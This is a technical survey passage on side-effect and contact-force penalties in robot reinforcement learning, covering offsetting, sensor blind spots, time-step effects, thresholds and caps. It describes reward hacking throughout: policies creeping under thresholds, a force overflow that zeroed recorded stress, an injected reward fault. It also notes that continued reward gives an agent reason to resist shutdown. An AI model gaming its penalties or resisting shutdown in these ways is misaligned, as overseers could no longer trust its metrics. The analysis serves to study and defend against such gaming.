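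Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, drew a general rule from such cases. Offsetting is desirable when it reverses something the agent did only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being safe. They argued that the baselines then available either removed all offsetting or allowed both kinds, and concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem that called for a new baseline.

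This rule determines which changes a robot should reverse, whereas the path criterion concerns whether reversing them repairs the harm. Moving a full cup to reach a pot is a means to the task, so by Lindner and colleagues' rule the robot should put the cup back. If the coffee has spilled, the robot should still return the cup, but doing so shouldn't cancel the whole penalty. Timing also matters, because closing the door protects the vase only if the robot does it before the wind gets in.

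In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested a way to keep the inaction baseline and prevent the bad offsetting. The designer rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete, for example with a point for each step that the vase is intact, instead of rewarding it once for the rescue. The agent would then lose future reward if it put the vase back on the belt.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for saving a vase might also outweigh the penalty for real side effects after the task is complete. Some tasks have no single completed state, because the agent earns reward at various points along the way. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. The last two objections matter less for a delivery task like ArmPointNav, which has a definite goal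 and ends once the robot reaches it, than they would for a household robot that works all day without a reset.

Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika (2020), proposed another fix in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. The inaction comparison restarts from the current scene whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase, the new comparison begins with the vase off the belt, so putting it back would count as a side effect.

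The proposal assumes that task rewards are rare and that the designer adds no extra rewards for progress. But in ArmPointNav the robot earns reward whenever it gets closer to its goal, so the comparison would restart at most steps, much as it does under the stepwise baseline. Even if only the pick-up and the delivery triggered a restart, the robot would have no reason to return a cup it had moved aside to reach its target, because the cup's new position would become part of the baseline at the pick-up.

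### Later proposals

Some later researchers accepted offsetting and focused on the final state. *All’s Well That Ends Well*, a 2022 workshop paper, studied penalties based on a general measure of distance between states and proved that their total depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment. Ni and colleagues' penalty is a special case, except in how it handles discounting. In grid experiments, the general version prevented side effects while letting agents finish their tasks. However, a penalty that depends only on final impact cannot count harm that leaves no trace in the final state.

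Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, instead distinguished offsetting by how soon it happens. They argued that undoing a temporary change soon afterwards is often good and, even when mistaken, may do little harm. Reversing an old change is riskier because people may have acted on it. For example, the robot should not push a cup back to where it used to stand if somebody has since put a hot pan there. Naiff and Goel suggested a compromise in which an agent plans over a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing for that period. This would encourage offsetting within the period but not after it, and the penalty would miss any effects that appeared later. A 200-step kitchen episode would probably fit within one such period, so the proposal would change little about the incentives of Ni and colleagues' agents.

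*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. This baseline removes the incentive to undo the vase's rescue, but also any incentive to put the cup back.

Another approach bases the penalty on what the agent could still do afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Breaking a vase lowers that reward because nobody can put flowers in it any more. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives this idea a theoretical basis by assuming that the agent learns its true objective only after a delay, so it should stay able to pursue many different ones.

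Such a measure would treat the empty cup as fully restored but would penalize the snapped handle, since nobody could lift the cup by it later. It would also penalize the spilled coffee if serving it was one of the possible future tasks. It would still add no penalty for the person who reached for the cup while it was away, because the cup is back in its place and ready for any later use.

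## What a contact-force penalty measures and what it misses

A contact-force penalty can cover harm that a displacement penalty misses, such as cracking a glass without moving it. But designers can measure force in several ways, and a robot can keep one measurement low while another reaches a damaging level.

### Five measurements of a push

A robot might damage a glass by knocking or squeezing it. One finger might knock it from one side for a twentieth of a second with a force of 20 newtons (N), about the weight of a two-kilogram bag of flour. Or two fingers might close on it from opposite sides, each building up to 20 N over two seconds and then holding that force for ten more.

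| Measurement | Unit | Damage it helps to predict | Knock | Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force: the highest force reached | N | Cracks in brittle objects | 20 | 20 per finger |
| Sustained force: time above a level, here 10 N | s | Bruised fruit, crushed cartons, overheated motors | 0.05 | 11 |
| Impact: the rise in force from one time step to the next, here 0.05 s | N | Chips and wear from sudden blows | 20 | 0.5 |
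| Impulse: force multiplied by time | N·s | Objects that topple or slide away | 1 | about 220 per finger |
| Net force: the sum of all forces on the glass, taking direction into account | N | Sudden movement of the whole object | 20 | 0 sideways |

A penalty on impact would be large for the knock and tiny for the squeeze, while a penalty on sustained force would be tiny for the knock and large for the squeeze. A penalty on peak force would be the same for both. None of the five includes contact area, although 20 N through the tip of a screwdriver does more damage than 20 N through a soft fingertip.

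Aircraft braking shows why engineers set several limits at once. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) evolved programs to control a cable that stops aircraft on a runway. Genetic programming creates many programs, keeps the ones that score best, and recombines and alters them to make the next generation. The programs had to keep the force in the cable below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, and the force on the aircraft's hook below what its structure could bear.

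Feldt later analyzed 400 such programs in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* and found that none exceeded the cable limit. Most had trouble with the pilot limit when a light aircraft came in fast. A braking force of about 110 kN slows a four-tonne aircraft at 2.8 g, so a penalty on cable force alone could have stayed at zero while the pilot was over the limit.

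### A penalty on sudden rises in force

In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) penalized impact because they wanted a robot hand to handle fragile objects without wearing itself out. They argued that limiting motor strength would not work because hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a brief high force, which the limit would have to permit all the time.

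For each fingertip, they define impact as:

m = max(0, force at the next step − force now)

A fall in force therefore counts as zero. They then calculate how acceptable the impact is, on a scale from 0 to 1, with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ₁(m − λ₂)))

Here λ₂ is the impact at which acceptability is one half, and λ₁ sets how steeply the curve falls around that point. Huang and colleagues set both to 2. The term added to the reward at each step is:

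−Σ (1 − a(m)) × m

Σ is a sum over the fingertips. A small impact is almost fully acceptable, so its penalty is much less than its size in newtons, while the penalty for a large impact is nearly its full size. Huang and colleagues say the curve would ideally give the probability of damage from an impact of each size, but they had too little data on damage to estimate that, so they chose the sigmoid instead.

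In their example of gentleness, a robot has to push a heavy object with 20 N. Reaching 20 N in a fraction of a second is more likely to cause damage than building up to it over several seconds. The table shows the penalty for one fingertip, before discounting, for different ways of reaching 20 N. Their robot took 20 steps per second.

| Rise per step | Steps | Time taken | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
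| 20 N | 1 | 0.05 s | 20.0 |
| 4 N | 5 | 0.25 s | 19.6 |
| 2 N | 10 | 0.5 s | 10.0 |
| 1 N | 20 | 1 s | 2.4 |
| 0.5 N | 40 | 2 s | 0.95 |
| 0.25 N | 80 | 4 s | 0.59 |

For a rise of 0.5 N, acceptability is about 0.953, so the penalty is 0.047 × 0.5, or 0.024, per step and 0.95 over forty steps. Slowing down further reduces the total only a little. Even the smallest rise has an acceptability of only 0.982, so the total can't fall below 0.36.

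Huang and colleagues wanted the force to rise slowly, so a policy that learns to do this behaves as intended. But once the finger is pressing with 20 N and the force stops rising, the robot can hold that force for any length of time without further penalty. This is harmless to a cast-iron pan but may crush a ripe tomato.

The formula also puts no effective limit on the force of a slow squeeze. If the force rises by 0.5 N per step, each extra newton adds 0.047 to the penalty, so a finger could build up to 100 N over ten seconds with a total penalty of 4.7. A single 5 N tap gets a slightly larger penalty of 5.0.

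Dividing a push among the fingers also lowers the penalty. A 2.5 N rise in force on one fingertip incurs a penalty of 1.8, but a 0.5 N rise on each of five fingertips incurs 0.12 in total. Some of this reduction is justified, since each finger presses less hard at its own contact point, but a thin-walled cup may still collapse under the combined squeeze.

A penalty on total force would penalize holding and carrying, because a robot has to support a two-kilogram pan with about 20 N for as long as it holds it. To avoid this, the designer would have to decide how much force each object needs and penalize only the excess. Huang and colleagues did not attempt this, but they named total force and motor torque as quantities their approach could minimize in future work.

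### What the histograms could show

Huang and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated five-fingered hand with a single block. In the first experiment, the hand had no task, only a reward for curiosity. Throughout training, the largest impact in each attempt ranged from 5 to 15 N without the penalty and from 0 to 5 N with it.

These histograms leave out attempts with no impact, so they show how hard the hand touched things when it made contact. With one of the two curiosity rewards tested, the penalized hand mostly waved its fingers about and touched little. The other, which rewarded surprising levels of penalty, produced more gentle touching.

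In the second experiment, the robot earned 1 point for pressing the block with more than 5 N. Policies trained on this reward alone learned quickly but hit the block hard. Policies that also had the penalty and the second curiosity reward learned just as quickly and raised the force gradually. (With the penalty and no curiosity reward, they avoided the block altogether.)

Each successful attempt ended as soon as the force passed 5 N, so the robot had no chance to hold a high force. The formula does not penalize holding a force, but these experiments could not show whether training would lead a policy to exploit that gap.

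The third experiment used a fragile block. If the impact exceeded 3 N, the block broke, the attempt ended, and the policy lost half a point. Policies without the penalty broke the block a few times and then avoided it, while those with the penalty learned the task better. But the breakage rule uses the same measurement as the penalty, so a slow squeeze to 100 N would leave the block intact. Balaji and colleagues' later tests, described above, have a similar weakness.

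Huang and colleagues repeated both pressing tasks on a real hand, and the penalty combined with the second curiosity reward again gave the best results. For these real-hand tests, they also attached a force sensor to the block. A sensor on the object is a good way to look for evasion because it can register a push from a part of the hand that has no sensor.

### A force limit at the fingertips

*ClutterDexGrasp*, the 2025 system for grasping objects in clutter, penalizes the level of force, so holding a high force is no longer free. Its force term, r_force, is:

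- 1 if the z-direction contact force at any fingertip is above the threshold
- 0 otherwise

When the contact force exceeds a threshold, the reward drops by a fixed amount and the episode ends. Forces below the threshold are not penalized, and the penalty is the same however far the force exceeds it. Training begins with a threshold of 200 in the simulator's force units. Whenever the policy succeeds often enough, the threshold drops by 5, until it reaches 50. Starting with a loose limit lets the policy learn to grasp before it has to be gentle.

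To test these safety measures, the researchers compared policies with and without them in scenes neither had seen. They recorded the highest contact force in each attempt and averaged it:

| Policy | Mean peak force (simulator units) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety stage | 80.6 | 88.9% |
| With the safety stage | 43.2 | 87.0% |

The force fell by 46%, while the success rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. Without the safety stage, the policy poked, jabbed or squeezed objects. This is good evidence that training under a force limit can make a robot gentler with little loss of success. The comparison removes the penalty and the termination rule together, so it doesn't show which of them had the larger effect.

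Another comparison in the same work shows that a robot can become gentler without any force penalty. Some policies received the distance from each part of the hand to the nearest surfaces of the target and the other objects, while others received only part of this information or none. None of these policies had the safety stage. Their success rates were similar, but the policies with full information used much less force. They nudged objects aside and came in at an angle, while the others often reached straight down through the clutter. Ni and colleagues' robots, described earlier, also caused less disturbance when they could see and move better.

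The force term has several blind spots:

- It reads one direction. If a finger pushes at 60 degrees to the z-axis, only half the force counts, so the finger can push with 100 units before the reading reaches 50.
- It reads only the fingertips. The palm, the backs of the fingers and the arm can press on an object without affecting it.
- It doesn't register contact between objects, such as a box that the hand shoves into a glass.
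- It doesn't register the table. The researchers turned off collisions between the hand and the table during this training, and instead ended the episode if a fingertip sank into the surface.

The paper doesn't specify whether z is vertical in the room or an axis that turns with the finger. If it is vertical, the formula may also miss downward forces on the finger. When a finger presses down on a box, the box pushes the finger up, which gives a positive reading. When a finger pulls up on something stuck, the reading is negative, so it never exceeds 50. Taking the absolute value would fix this, but the published formula doesn't do so.

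These gaps follow from the formula. The researchers did not report a policy that pushed sideways or used its palm to keep the reading low, and did not break down the peak forces by direction or by part of the hand. On the real robot, they added a separate limit on the force at the end of the arm, and the robot gently raised its hand if the force exceeded that limit.

### Forces that cancel

Many simulators report the net contact force on a body, which is the vector sum of the forces from all its contacts. Equal forces in opposite directions cancel, so if two fingers pinch a glass with 50 N each, the net sideways force on the glass is zero, the same as if they were not touching it.

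Isaac Gym, the simulator used in *ClutterDexGrasp*, gave the net contact force on each body and could not separate the individual contacts, as a developer confirmed in the forum thread *Getting Contact Points/State from IsaacGym environment*. Its force sensors, a separate tool, also include gravity and joint forces. According to the documentation page *Force Sensors*, a sensor reads zero net force for a body resting on the ground, because the ground pushes up as hard as gravity pulls down.

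Newer simulators offer similar readings. Isaac Sim sums the three-component forces of all contacts assigned to a sensor. Genesis World's *Rigid collision* describes a net contact force that excludes gravity, so for a body resting on the ground it equals the body's weight. Two correctly working sensors can therefore give different readings for the same cup on the same table.

In Isaac Lab, a toolkit for training robots in Isaac Sim, the net contact force includes only normal forces, those at right angles to the surfaces in contact, and leaves out friction, according to *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data*. If two fingers hold a straight-sided glass in the air, the normal forces cancel and friction carries the weight. A sensor on the glass would read zero whether the fingers squeezed with 5 N or 50 N. The glass would also stay in place relative to the hand,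 so neither the reading nor the glass's position in the hand would distinguish a careful grip from a crushing one.

Whether forces cancel depends on which body carries the sensor. Each fingertip in the pinch is a separate body with one contact, so a sensor on either finger reads the full 50 N. But a finger jammed between two heavy boxes has contacts on opposite sides, and their forces cancel. Forces also cancel when the robot presses a glass against a wall, if the sensor is on the glass. The glass barely moves, so the robot could crush it while both the contact-force and displacement penalties stay small.

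Designers can keep opposite forces from cancelling by adding only their magnitudes. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, each fingertip had a four-by-four grid of touch sensors. They summed the absolute values of each grid's readings, so opposite forces on one fingertip added up. The sum still doesn't record where the force acts. If a 10 N load shifts from the middle of the fingertip to its edge, the total stays the same and the impact is zero.

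Some simulators also let the designer choose how a sensor measures contact forces. The contact sensor that mujocolab documents for MuJoCo, another simulator, can either add all contacts into a net force or keep only the strongest contact. The second setting would register a pinch but miss many small forces that together do damage. Isaac Lab's *Contact Sensor* explains how to filter the reading so that a sensor on one finger measures only the force from a chosen object. With one sensor per finger, a designer could add the magnitudes of the two pushes on the glass and get 100 N.

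A filtered reading also excludes contact with every object the designer did not choose. Isaac Sim's *Contact Sensor* describes a filter by region, which discards any contact outside the sensor pad, as a real pad would. The default setup of a robot hand documented by DexRobot has touch sensors only on the fingertips, so a blow from the palm doesn't register. Each sensor gives the strength of the force in newtons but not its direction, so the readings can't cancel when added.

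### Readings that depend on the time step

A force reading also depends on the simulator's time step. The physics engine in Isaac Sim calculates an impulse for each contact. According to a reply in the forum thread *Isaac Sim Contact Sensor*, the user divides that impulse by the time step, usually 1/60 of a second, to get a force.

Suppose a one-kilogram hand hits a shelf at half a metre per second and stops within one simulation step. The impulse is 0.5 N·s. The force reading is 30 N if the step is a sixtieth of a second, but 100 N if it is 0.005 seconds, as in Isaac Lab's example code. A 50 N limit would therefore allow this collision with the longer step and forbid it with the shorter one.

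Huang and colleagues' penalty changes in the opposite direction. At their 20 steps per second, a rise to 20 N over a quarter of a second incurs a penalty of 19.6. At 100 steps per second, the same rise is split into 25 increases of 0.8 N, and the penalty is 1.7. Anyone who reuses the formula on a faster controller has to adjust λ₂, or most of the penalty disappears.

Long time steps can also create forces that would not exist in reality. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes an experiment in which researchers evolved soft simulated creatures to move across the ground. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed them back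 out, and the force of these corrections made them drift across the ground. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator handled contact with the ground.

### When the reading is wrong

Some force penalties have had no effect because the measured force was always zero. The best-documented case is Ant, a standard test in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Its reward subtracts a small multiple of the squared contact forces. On GitHub, a user reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of the 111 numbers describing the robot's state were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0. Those numbers were the contact forces, and some should have been nonzero because the robot was standing on the ground. Humanoid, another walking test, had the same fault.

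Raising the penalty would have made no difference, because the contact-force reading stayed at zero whatever the robot did. For the same reason, a robot that stamped its feet wasn't evading the penalty. One user asked whether published results from these tests were still reliable. Another answered that comparisons between methods on the same version were as valid as before, but comparisons across versions were pointless. That is reasonable for walking speed, but the problem is worse for gentleness, because training with the fault never rewarded a policy for landing softly.

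The documentation for Gymnasium's *Ant*, the current version, still warns about the fault in version 3 and earlier. Version 4 left contact forces out unless the user asked for them. Version 5 always includes the penalty, but it is weak. Each force counts as at most 1, so the total can't exceed about 0.04 per step, while the robot earns 1 per step for staying upright.

Newer software also produces faulty readings. One Isaac Sim user's sensor listed contacts but gave them zero impulse. In *Noisy net contact force on uneven mesh terrain*, an Isaac Gym user found that the net force on a plain cube fluctuated when it sat on rough ground. A simple check before training is to rest an object of known weight on the robot's hand and compare the reading with the weight, provided that type of sensor shouldn't read zero in this test.

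A fault that depends on the robot's behaviour is more dangerous, because training can find it. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, describe an example from 1997, when Feldt was evolving programs to brake aircraft in simulation. He expected a good program to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. When the hook caught the cable, these programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed all three.

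This meets the definition of evasion because the recorded force fell while the real force would have been enormous. An evolutionary algorithm produced it, but reinforcement learning also favours whatever scores well. The scores were also a reason for suspicion. In Feldt's 1998 experiment, the best of 80 evolved programs still broke at least one limit in 392 of 10,000 test landings.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) deliberately adds a fault of this kind to Ant to test how reinforcement learning responds. When the total contact force exceeds 400 and the robot's forward speed exceeds 3.5, the reward rises by 10 times the force. This imitates a walking robot whose hard footfalls overload its motion sensors, which then overestimate its speed. The bonus is at least 4,000 per step, so hard footfalls bring far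 more reward than walking well.

A policy trained with this bonus by a standard learning algorithm walked worse than one trained on the correct reward. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking high contact forces makes movement unstable. The result shows that a faulty force reading can make a trained policy worse. It doesn't show how often real sensors fail this way, because the researchers wrote the fault into the reward themselves.

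One defence checks each surprising experience before the robot learns from it. The program trains two copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both using what it has learned about rewards so far. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience. In the Ant task, a robot trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained on the correct reward.

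A simpler method worked about as well on average. The robot first learned to predict rewards using data from random movements, which rarely trigger the fault. It then trained on those predictions without updating the predictor. But in one of ten runs, the policy exploited errors in the predictions instead of the fault, and its walking collapsed.

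## Thresholds, caps and budgets that leave some disturbance free

Even when a force or displacement reading is correct, the penalty formula may ignore part of it. Designers often add a threshold, below which the measured quantity incurs no penalty, or a cap, above which a larger violation adds no further penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, they set a cost budget. All three have practical uses, but a policy can reduce its penalty under a threshold by spreading a disturbance thinly, and under a cap by concentrating it in one blow. A cost budget lets harmless episodes offset a rare accident.

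Experiments show that trained policies settle near a threshold. The other behaviours in this section follow from how the penalties are calculated, but seem not to have been documented in trained manipulation policies.

### Why designers want a threshold

Some tasks are impossible without pressing on things. A robot that doesn't know exactly where a hole is has to feel for it with the peg, and a snap-fit connector closes only if the robot pushes hard enough to deform it. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained robots for assembly work of this kind with the following penalty:

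−β × max(0, F − F_th)

F is the strength of the contact force on the robot's hand, F_th is the threshold, and β is the penalty per newton above it. The table gives the penalty for four pushes, with β = 1 and a threshold of 10 N.

| Push | Force added up over steps | Penalty with threshold | Penalty without threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 N for 100 steps | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 N for 12 steps | 120 | 0 | 120 |
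| 12 N for 10 steps | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| 30 N for 4 steps | 120 | 80 | 120 |

Without the threshold, the reward would penalize all contact force, including the force the robot needs to find the hole. With the threshold, a hard push incurs a large penalty even if it is short, while a gentle push incurs none, however long it lasts. That suits a metal peg, but it also lets the robot lean on something soft indefinitely without penalty.

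Noseworthy and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that had to insert an 8 mm peg with half a millimetre of clearance, running 45 trials of each version. The full method succeeded in 84% of trials. A version trained without the penalty succeeded in 64% with a softer controller setting and 71% with a stiffer one. Relative to the softer version, adding the penalty lowered the mean force from 6.9 N to 5.5 N but not the peak force, which was 11.9 N without the penalty and 12.8 N with it.

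The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from the task of threading a nut onto a bolt. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of the gripper. The penalty does not measure slipping, so this is an independent sign that it reduced a real harm and not just the quantity it measures.

The policy receives the threshold as an input and trains with many values, so a user can change the threshold later without retraining. If nobody knows how much force a connector needs, the robot starts at 7.5 N. If it runs out of time before predicting success, it raises the threshold and tries again. This worked for a connector that needed 15 N. However, a robot could also run out of time because the parts are misaligned, and raising the threshold would then allow more force where it does damage.

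Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, used the same kind of penalty, with a weight of 0.02 per newton, to train a policy that corrects an arm's movements when the arm touches something. They also gave the policy a target force at least 1 N below the threshold, because a robot that aims for the threshold will sometimes exceed it.

In one test, two hands squeezed a box while a script commanded each hand to a point up to 17.5 cm inside the box. With a conventional controller, the simulated force on the palms rose with the commanded depth. The trained policy kept the force at or below its 2 N threshold at every depth.

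Their formula still leaves a small gap, because it averages the force over each policy step, which covers three simulator steps. A 6 N spike in one simulator step, with no force in the other two, averages 2 N and so receives the same penalty as a steady 2 N push.

### Policies settle near the threshold

A threshold also makes a task easier to learn. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to pick up objects with a hook and deliver them. They penalized changes in its commands from one step to the next only when those changes exceeded a threshold. In simulation, they tried penalty weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0 on the hooking part of the task.

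With the threshold, the drone learned the task at all three weights, although the largest was more than three times the combined weight of the rewards for hooking. Without the threshold, it learned only at a weight of 0.02, and training later became unstable. At the larger weights, its commands were very smooth, but it did not hook the object. Any attempt requires some change in the commands, so without a threshold every attempt is penalized.

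Jin and colleagues then varied the threshold. Lower thresholds led to smoother commands and made little difference to the task reward. The drone could therefore have flown more smoothly under the higher thresholds with little loss of task reward, but the extra smoothness would not have increased its total reward.

Speed followed a similar pattern on the real drone. The penalty applied above 0.8 m/s, and the drone averaged 0.803 m/s, compared with 1.097 m/s for a policy trained without the penalty. It still spent 30% of its trajectory above 0.9 m/s, compared with 75% for the unpenalized policy. At 0.9 m/s along one axis, the penalty is 0.03 per step, while the reward for bringing the object to its target can reach 1.6 per step. The policy had probably learned to incur a small penalty rather than evade it, although differences between the simulator and real flight may also have contributed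 to the higher speeds.

These tests measured smoothness and speed, not damage, and results from a drone may not carry over to a robot arm in a kitchen. But they suggest that a designer who sets a force threshold at 20 N should expect pushes of about 20 N wherever pushing saves time, and should check that the objects in the room can withstand that force for a whole episode.

### Moving an object in small steps

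A threshold on the change per step is easier to get around than a threshold on the total. Suppose a detector flags any object that moves by 1 mm or more in one step. A designer might choose this threshold to ignore the tiny movements of objects settling on a counter. If the arm pushes a glass by 0.9 mm per step for 200 steps, the detector never flags it, but the glass travels 18 cm and may fall off the counter.

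Ni and colleagues used a 1 mm limit of this kind in the prediction task they gave some of their agents, but not in their penalty. At 15 per metre, the penalty for the 18 cm would be 2.7 before discounting, however slowly the glass moved. Slow movement would escape the penalty only if a designer used the detector's output as the penalty.

Measuring displacement from the starting position fixes this. The glass is 0.9 mm from where it started after one step and 1.8 mm after two, so a 1 mm threshold flags it at the second step.

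Discounting would make this kind of deliberate creeping unattractive in a task like ArmPointNav, where the arm earns more by finishing sooner. At 20 steps per second, 0.9 mm per step is only 1.8 cm per second. Creeping is more plausible where the arm has to move slowly anyway, for example while it lowers a full cup onto a crowded tray with its elbow resting against a bottle.

The same problem can arise with force. The documentation for AI Habitat, software that trains simulated home robots, lists a default minimum force of 20 N under *RobotForceMeasurementConfig class* but does not explain how the software applies it. If the software ignores smaller forces, a robot could push with 19 N for 200 steps and add nothing to its recorded total, instead of 3,800 N.

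### Tolerances for each object and for all objects together

If a room contains 20 objects that the robot should leave alone, the designer must decide whether the tolerance applies to each object's displacement or to their combined displacement.

| What the robot moved | At most 1 cm for each object | At most 1 cm in total | At most 20 cm in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 objects, by 0.9 cm each | Passes | Fails | Passes |
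| One glass, by 15 cm | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| All 20 objects, by 0.4 mm each | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A tolerance of 1 cm per object lets the robot move every object in the room slightly without penalty. The total displacement can reach 20 cm with 20 objects and a metre with 100. These small movements may be harmless if the objects stand well apart on a table, but not if they are balanced on one another.

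Ni and colleagues applied their tolerance of about a centimetre to the total movement of all objects. This is the strictest of the three rules, and it gets stricter as objects are added. With 20 objects in the room, each can move only half a millimetre on average. A less strict rule might raise the total to 1 cm per object, or 20 cm for 20 objects, but the robot could then push a single glass the full 20 cm. Combining two limits, such as 1 cm for each object and 5 cm in total, would prevent the robot from pushing one object a long way and from nudging all 20 by a centimetre each.

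Applying a threshold to each direction separately can also leave a total speed above the threshold unpenalized. Jin and colleagues' printed formula for the speed penalty subtracts the threshold from each component of the drone's velocity. A drone could therefore move at 0.8 m/s along all three axes, a total speed of 1.39 m/s, without any penalty. The formula also takes no absolute value, so motion in the negative direction along an axis would go unpenalized at any speed.

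A sensor can apply such a threshold before the reward code receives the reading. The contact-force sensor in Genesis World has an optional minimum, applied to each axis, below which it reports zero. With a minimum of 5 N, a push of 4.9 N along each of the three axes would have a magnitude of 8.5 N but register as zero. The sensor also has an optional maximum, which acts as a cap. Both are off by default.

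### How a cap makes one hard blow cheap

Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, trained a simulated home robot in separate skills, such as picking up an object, placing it and opening a drawer. In the Place skill, the robot loses this amount at every step:

min(0.001 × C, 0.2)

The penalty rises with the collision force C until C reaches 200 N, and then stays at 0.2. If the forces in an episode add up to more than 7,500 N, the robot loses another point and the episode ends. For comparison, the robot earns 1 point for releasing the object within 15 cm of its goal and 2.5 points for completing the skill.

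A single step with a force of 4,800 N, roughly the weight of half a tonne, incurs a penalty of 0.2. Pushing with 200 N for 24 steps incurs a penalty of 4.8, more than the two rewards combined. The forces add up to 4,800 N in both cases, so neither ends the episode.

A single blow becomes advantageous at much lower forces. To shove a heavy pot aside, the robot could push with 100 N for ten steps, for a total penalty of 1.0, or with 1,000 N for one step, for a penalty of 0.2. Both deliver the same impulse, but the second is more likely to crack the pot. Without the cap, a penalty of 0.001 per newton would total 1.0 in either case, so the cap alone creates the preference for the harder blow.

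Caps are useful because simulators can report enormous forces when two bodies overlap by mistake. Without a cap, the penalty for one false reading of 4,800 N would exceed the reward for a successful placement. But the formula's only input is the force reading, so the cap also limits the penalty for a real blow.

Some penalties do not depend on the size of the force. The *collision_reward* function in BEHAVIOR, the household benchmark described earlier, subtracts a fixed amount, 0.1 by default, for each step in which the robot is in collision. At that setting, a robot loses 1.0 for brushing against a curtain for ten steps and 0.1 for breaking a window in one step.

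Other skills in the set trained by Gu and colleagues have different gaps. The drawer-opening skill has no collision penalty. An episode fails if the drawer moves 10 cm or more in one step, but the robot can pull it the required 40 cm in five steps of 8 cm. For comparison, the researchers also trained a single policy to do the whole task, and removed the collision penalty and force limit to make training easier.

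None of this establishes that the Place policy learned to strike objects. Success rates don't show whether it did, because they don't measure how force was distributed over time. An experimenter could train the same skill with and without the cap and compare the largest force in any one step. If the capped policy had a lower total penalty but higher peak forces, that would be evidence of evasion.

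### A minimum or a maximum?

For the Pick skill, Gu and colleagues give the penalty as max(0.001 × C, 0.2), with "max" where the Place formula has "min". The published rewards for the original skills in Habitat 2.0, the simulator they used, also have "max", but with 1.0 in place of 0.2. The "min" and "max" versions reward opposite behaviour, and the table compares their total penalties over 24 steps.

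| Behaviour over 24 steps | Cost with "min" | Cost with "max" |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | 4.8 |
| 200 N at every step | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4,800 N in one step, then no contact | 0.2 | 9.4 |

With "max", the robot loses 0.2 reward at every step even if it touches nothing. Forces up to 200 N add nothing to this penalty, but above that threshold it grows without a cap, so one hard blow is the most heavily penalized way to push.

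The constant penalty would also give the robot a reason to end a difficult episode early. If the task needed another 100 steps, the robot would lose 20 points, probably more than it could gain by finishing. Picking up the wrong object ends the episode and incurs a 1-point penalty, so a robot following this formula might do that on purpose.

The "max" is probably a misprint for "min". Gu and colleagues use "min" with the same numbers in their navigation and Place rewards. A constant penalty of 0.2 would also be an odd way to discourage collisions, particularly since the Pick formula already subtracts 0.002 per step for time.

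The settings in later software suggest the same thing, but not conclusively. AI Habitat's `RearrangePickRewardMeasurementConfig` class lists a force penalty of 0.0001 per newton and a `max_force_pen` of 0.01, a name that suggests a cap. If so, the penalty would stop growing at 100 N. A blow of 4,800 N would then carry a penalty of 0.01, compared with a reward of 2 for picking up the object, so the per-step penalty would hardly matter.

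For placing an object, AI Habitat's PlaceRewardMeasurementConfig class sets the same value to zero by default. If the value is a cap, this removes the per-step force penalty and leaves only a penalty of 1 when excessive force ends the episode. If it is a minimum, the per-step penalty remains at 0.0001 per newton, with no cap. Anyone who reuses one of these rewards should therefore check, before training, what the function returns for zero force and for a very large force.

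### Limits on accumulated force

A limit on the force accumulated over an episode, such as the 7,500 N in the Place skill, stops a robot that collides repeatedly. It still allows a single hard collision that uses up the whole limit.

Later benchmarks kept this kind of limit. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilt the same household tasks in a faster simulator in which the robot has to grasp objects realistically. Each skill fails if the accumulated force exceeds a limit. The paper also uses accumulated force to select demonstrations for other policies to imitate, and one possible criterion is "less than 5,000 N". A single blow of 4,900 N would pass that criterion, while pushing with 26 N for 200 steps would fail.

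Shukla and colleagues found that selecting demonstrations with a particular behaviour biased the policies that imitated them towards that behaviour. If the selected demonstrations included hard blows, the new policies could learn them too, even though they were never trained on the reward that penalised those blows only lightly.

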